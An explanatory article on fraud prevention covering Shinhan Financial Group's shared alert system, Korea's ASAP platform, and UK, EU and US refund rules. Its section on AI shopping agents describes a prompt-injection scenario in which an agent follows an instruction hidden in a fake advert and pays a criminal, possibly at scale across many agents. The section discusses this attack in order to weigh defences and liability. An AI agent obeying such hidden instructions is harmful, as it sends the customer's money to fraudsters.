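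On 10 April 2026, South Korea's Shinhan Financial Group connected the fraud detection systems of its bank, card company, securities firm and life insurer. If the bank suspects that a customer is being scammed, the card company can now block a cash advance before the scammer gets that money too. According to group figures reported by DigitalToday, Shinhan analysed 1,111 alerts in about two weeks and found 41 abnormal transactions, preventing losses of about 800 million won. A machine-written summary in the OECD's *AI Fraud Detection System Prevents Voice Phishing Losses at Shinhan Financial Group* wrongly gives 8 billion won, a misreading of the Korean headlines.

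By the end of August the total had reached 182 cases and 3.44 billion won, according to Money Today's *Shinhan Financial Group Protects Over 3.4 Billion Won* (2026). The pace fell from about 20 cases a week in the first two weeks to about eight a week afterwards. Criminals may have adapted, or the first two weeks may have been unusual.

The figure for money saved is also too high because it includes the balances of accounts that Shinhan protected. If a scammer tries to take 3 million won from an account holding 50 million, stopping the payment could count as saving all 50 million. Some of the savings counted for the insurer include the cash value of policies that customers might have surrendered.

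To show that sharing alerts works, Shinhan would need to know how many of the 182 cases each company would have caught on its own, how many scams all of them missed and how many honest customers they blocked. It could share a random half of its alerts for a few months, then compare the losses of customers whose alerts were shared with the losses of those whose alerts were not. But some customers would then miss a warning that might have saved their money, so it would be easier to defend comparing branches that have joined with those that have not yet joined.

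A British firm told Frontier that after it introduced new machine-learning models, its losses were about half what it had forecast. It had also added payment holds, better warnings and customer education, so the difference cannot be attributed to the models alone. The forecast may also have been too high.

Companies have good reason to combine data because each sees only a limited number of scams, as the Financial Services Commission's *Authorities Propose Plans to Set Up Anti-vishing Platform Using Artificial Intelligence Analytics* (2025) points out. South Korea's national platform, ASAP, uses AI to analyse information from many firms. It prevented an estimated 66.36 billion won of potential scams between October 2025 and July 2026, according to the Commission's *Vice Chairman presides over joint meeting on anti-voice phishing measures* (2026), though that estimate depends on guessing what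 criminals would have taken.

### Honest customers, privacy and speed

A bank that has to refund scam victims will delay more legitimate payments. Suppose checking a held payment costs £10, and each scam the bank misses leads to a £1,000 refund. Holding payments is worth the cost if at least one in 100 is a scam, so the bank would accept delaying 99 honest customers to save one victim, without counting the time those customers lose.

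Frontier found more delays and warnings, mainly for riskier payments such as those to cryptocurrency firms, but little evidence of wider harm. People have continued to use Faster Payments more each year. Even when the average effect is small, a few people can be seriously harmed. If a bank mistakes a customer for a money mule, they may be unable to access their wages, and money-laundering law can prevent the bank from explaining why.

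Sharing data spreads such mistakes. If one Shinhan company wrongly flags a customer, the error could affect that person's bank account, credit card and investments. South Korean law used to restrict sharing customer information within a financial group, so Shinhan needed special permission. The group shares only details such as an identification number, the type and time of the transaction, and the level of risk.

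Since 4 August, South Korean banks, phone companies and investigators have been able to share suspicions of voice phishing through a platform called ASAP, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Voice Phishing Information Sharing Blocks 66.3 Billion Won in Damages*. In Britain, efforts to require data sharing have stalled. Small firms doubt the benefits would cover the cost, and the data is of little use until most firms take part.

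Fraud controls are harder to apply to fast payments. An instant euro transfer must arrive within ten seconds, so the bank has to assess its fraud risk almost immediately. It may be easier to slow the steps before a payment. Under the planned EU rules, a customer who raises a payment limit online or by phone would normally have to wait four hours before using the higher limit. The wait would give a fraud victim time to hang up and talk to somebody else, without delaying everyday transfers.

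### Purchases by AI agents

Personal AI agents create a different problem because the customer may not see a payment before it happens. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web and buy things through accounts the user connects, and the company opened them to $20-a-month subscribers in December 2026, according to Fortune.

Suppose a customer tells an agent to buy a second-hand bicycle for up to £400. The agent might misread an advert and buy a child's bicycle for £350. It might follow an instruction hidden in a fake advert and send £380 to a criminal. Or a thief might break into the customer's account with the AI company and have the agent buy £400 of gift cards. In all three cases the bank may see only a modest payment with the right credentials. As in the Bangladesh Bank theft, the credentials don't show that the customer wanted the payment.

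The bank could ask the customer to approve every purchase, but this would defeat much of the purpose of having an agent. Another approach is to record what the customer asked for. In the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google published in September 2025, the customer digitally signs a "mandate" setting out what the agent may buy and under what conditions. A shop or payment company can check the purchase against the mandate.

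A mandate to buy a bicycle would block a purchase of gift cards, provided the thief could not sign a new mandate, but it would allow the purchase of a child's bicycle unless the customer had specified a size. It would also do little against a fake advert that appears to offer exactly what the customer requested. A separate card with a low limit would at least cap the loss.

AI agents could also make fraud detection less reliable. Software trained on how people behave may flag a customer who makes five purchases in a few seconds at three in the morning. If the bank adjusts it to accept this from agents, a thief using an agent may get through too. But when a criminal has deceived a customer's agent, calling the customer might work better than it does in an ordinary scam, because the person who answers the phone hasn't been deceived.

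Many agents may use the same AI model, so a trick that works on one could work on thousands. If a fake shop took £40 from each of 50,000 customers, it would make £2 million without exceeding anyone's £400 limit. Even if Britain's refund scheme applied, banks could deduct up to £100 from each claim, so these customers could get nothing back.

It is also unclear whether the scheme would apply. It covers bank transfers that a consumer was deceived into authorising, but in this case the criminal deceived software. It does not cover card purchases, which have their own refund rules.

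The new EU rules may offer more protection. According to the law firm Linklaters, they treat a payment that a fraudster initiates or changes as unauthorised and make the payment provider liable. That should cover the thief's gift cards. A customer could argue that the hidden instruction also changed the payment, but a bank could reply that the agent was acting within the customer's mandate, and a court would probably have to decide.

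If the payment counts as unauthorised, an October ruling would help the customer. The case, described in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Payment services* (2026), involved a Polish bank customer who typed her login details into a fake website and lost about €700. The court decided that a bank must refund such a payment by the end of the next business day, even if it thinks the customer was grossly negligent. The only exception is when the bank reasonably suspects the customer of fraud and reports this to the authorities. The bank can try to recover the money later, but it must prove the negligence. Banks may argue that giving an AI agent access to an account was grossly negligent, but this would be hard to maintain if the bank had invited customers to connect one.

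American customers could be in a weaker position. Under US rules, if someone lends a bank card to a friend who spends more than agreed, the bank can generally treat the payments as authorised until the customer tells it to stop. The rule was written for people, but a bank might argue that it applies to AI agents too.

No fraudster is involved in the purchase of the child's bicycle, so the customer may have to return it to the seller or complain to the AI company. None of the refund rules in the table specifically makes an agent's developer share the loss, although the developer is best placed to train the agent to ignore hidden instructions. Britain gave receiving banks a reason to look for money mules by making the banks pay half of each refund. A similar split could give developers a reason to make agents harder to fool, but developers would have to keep records of what the customer asked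 for and why the agent paid.
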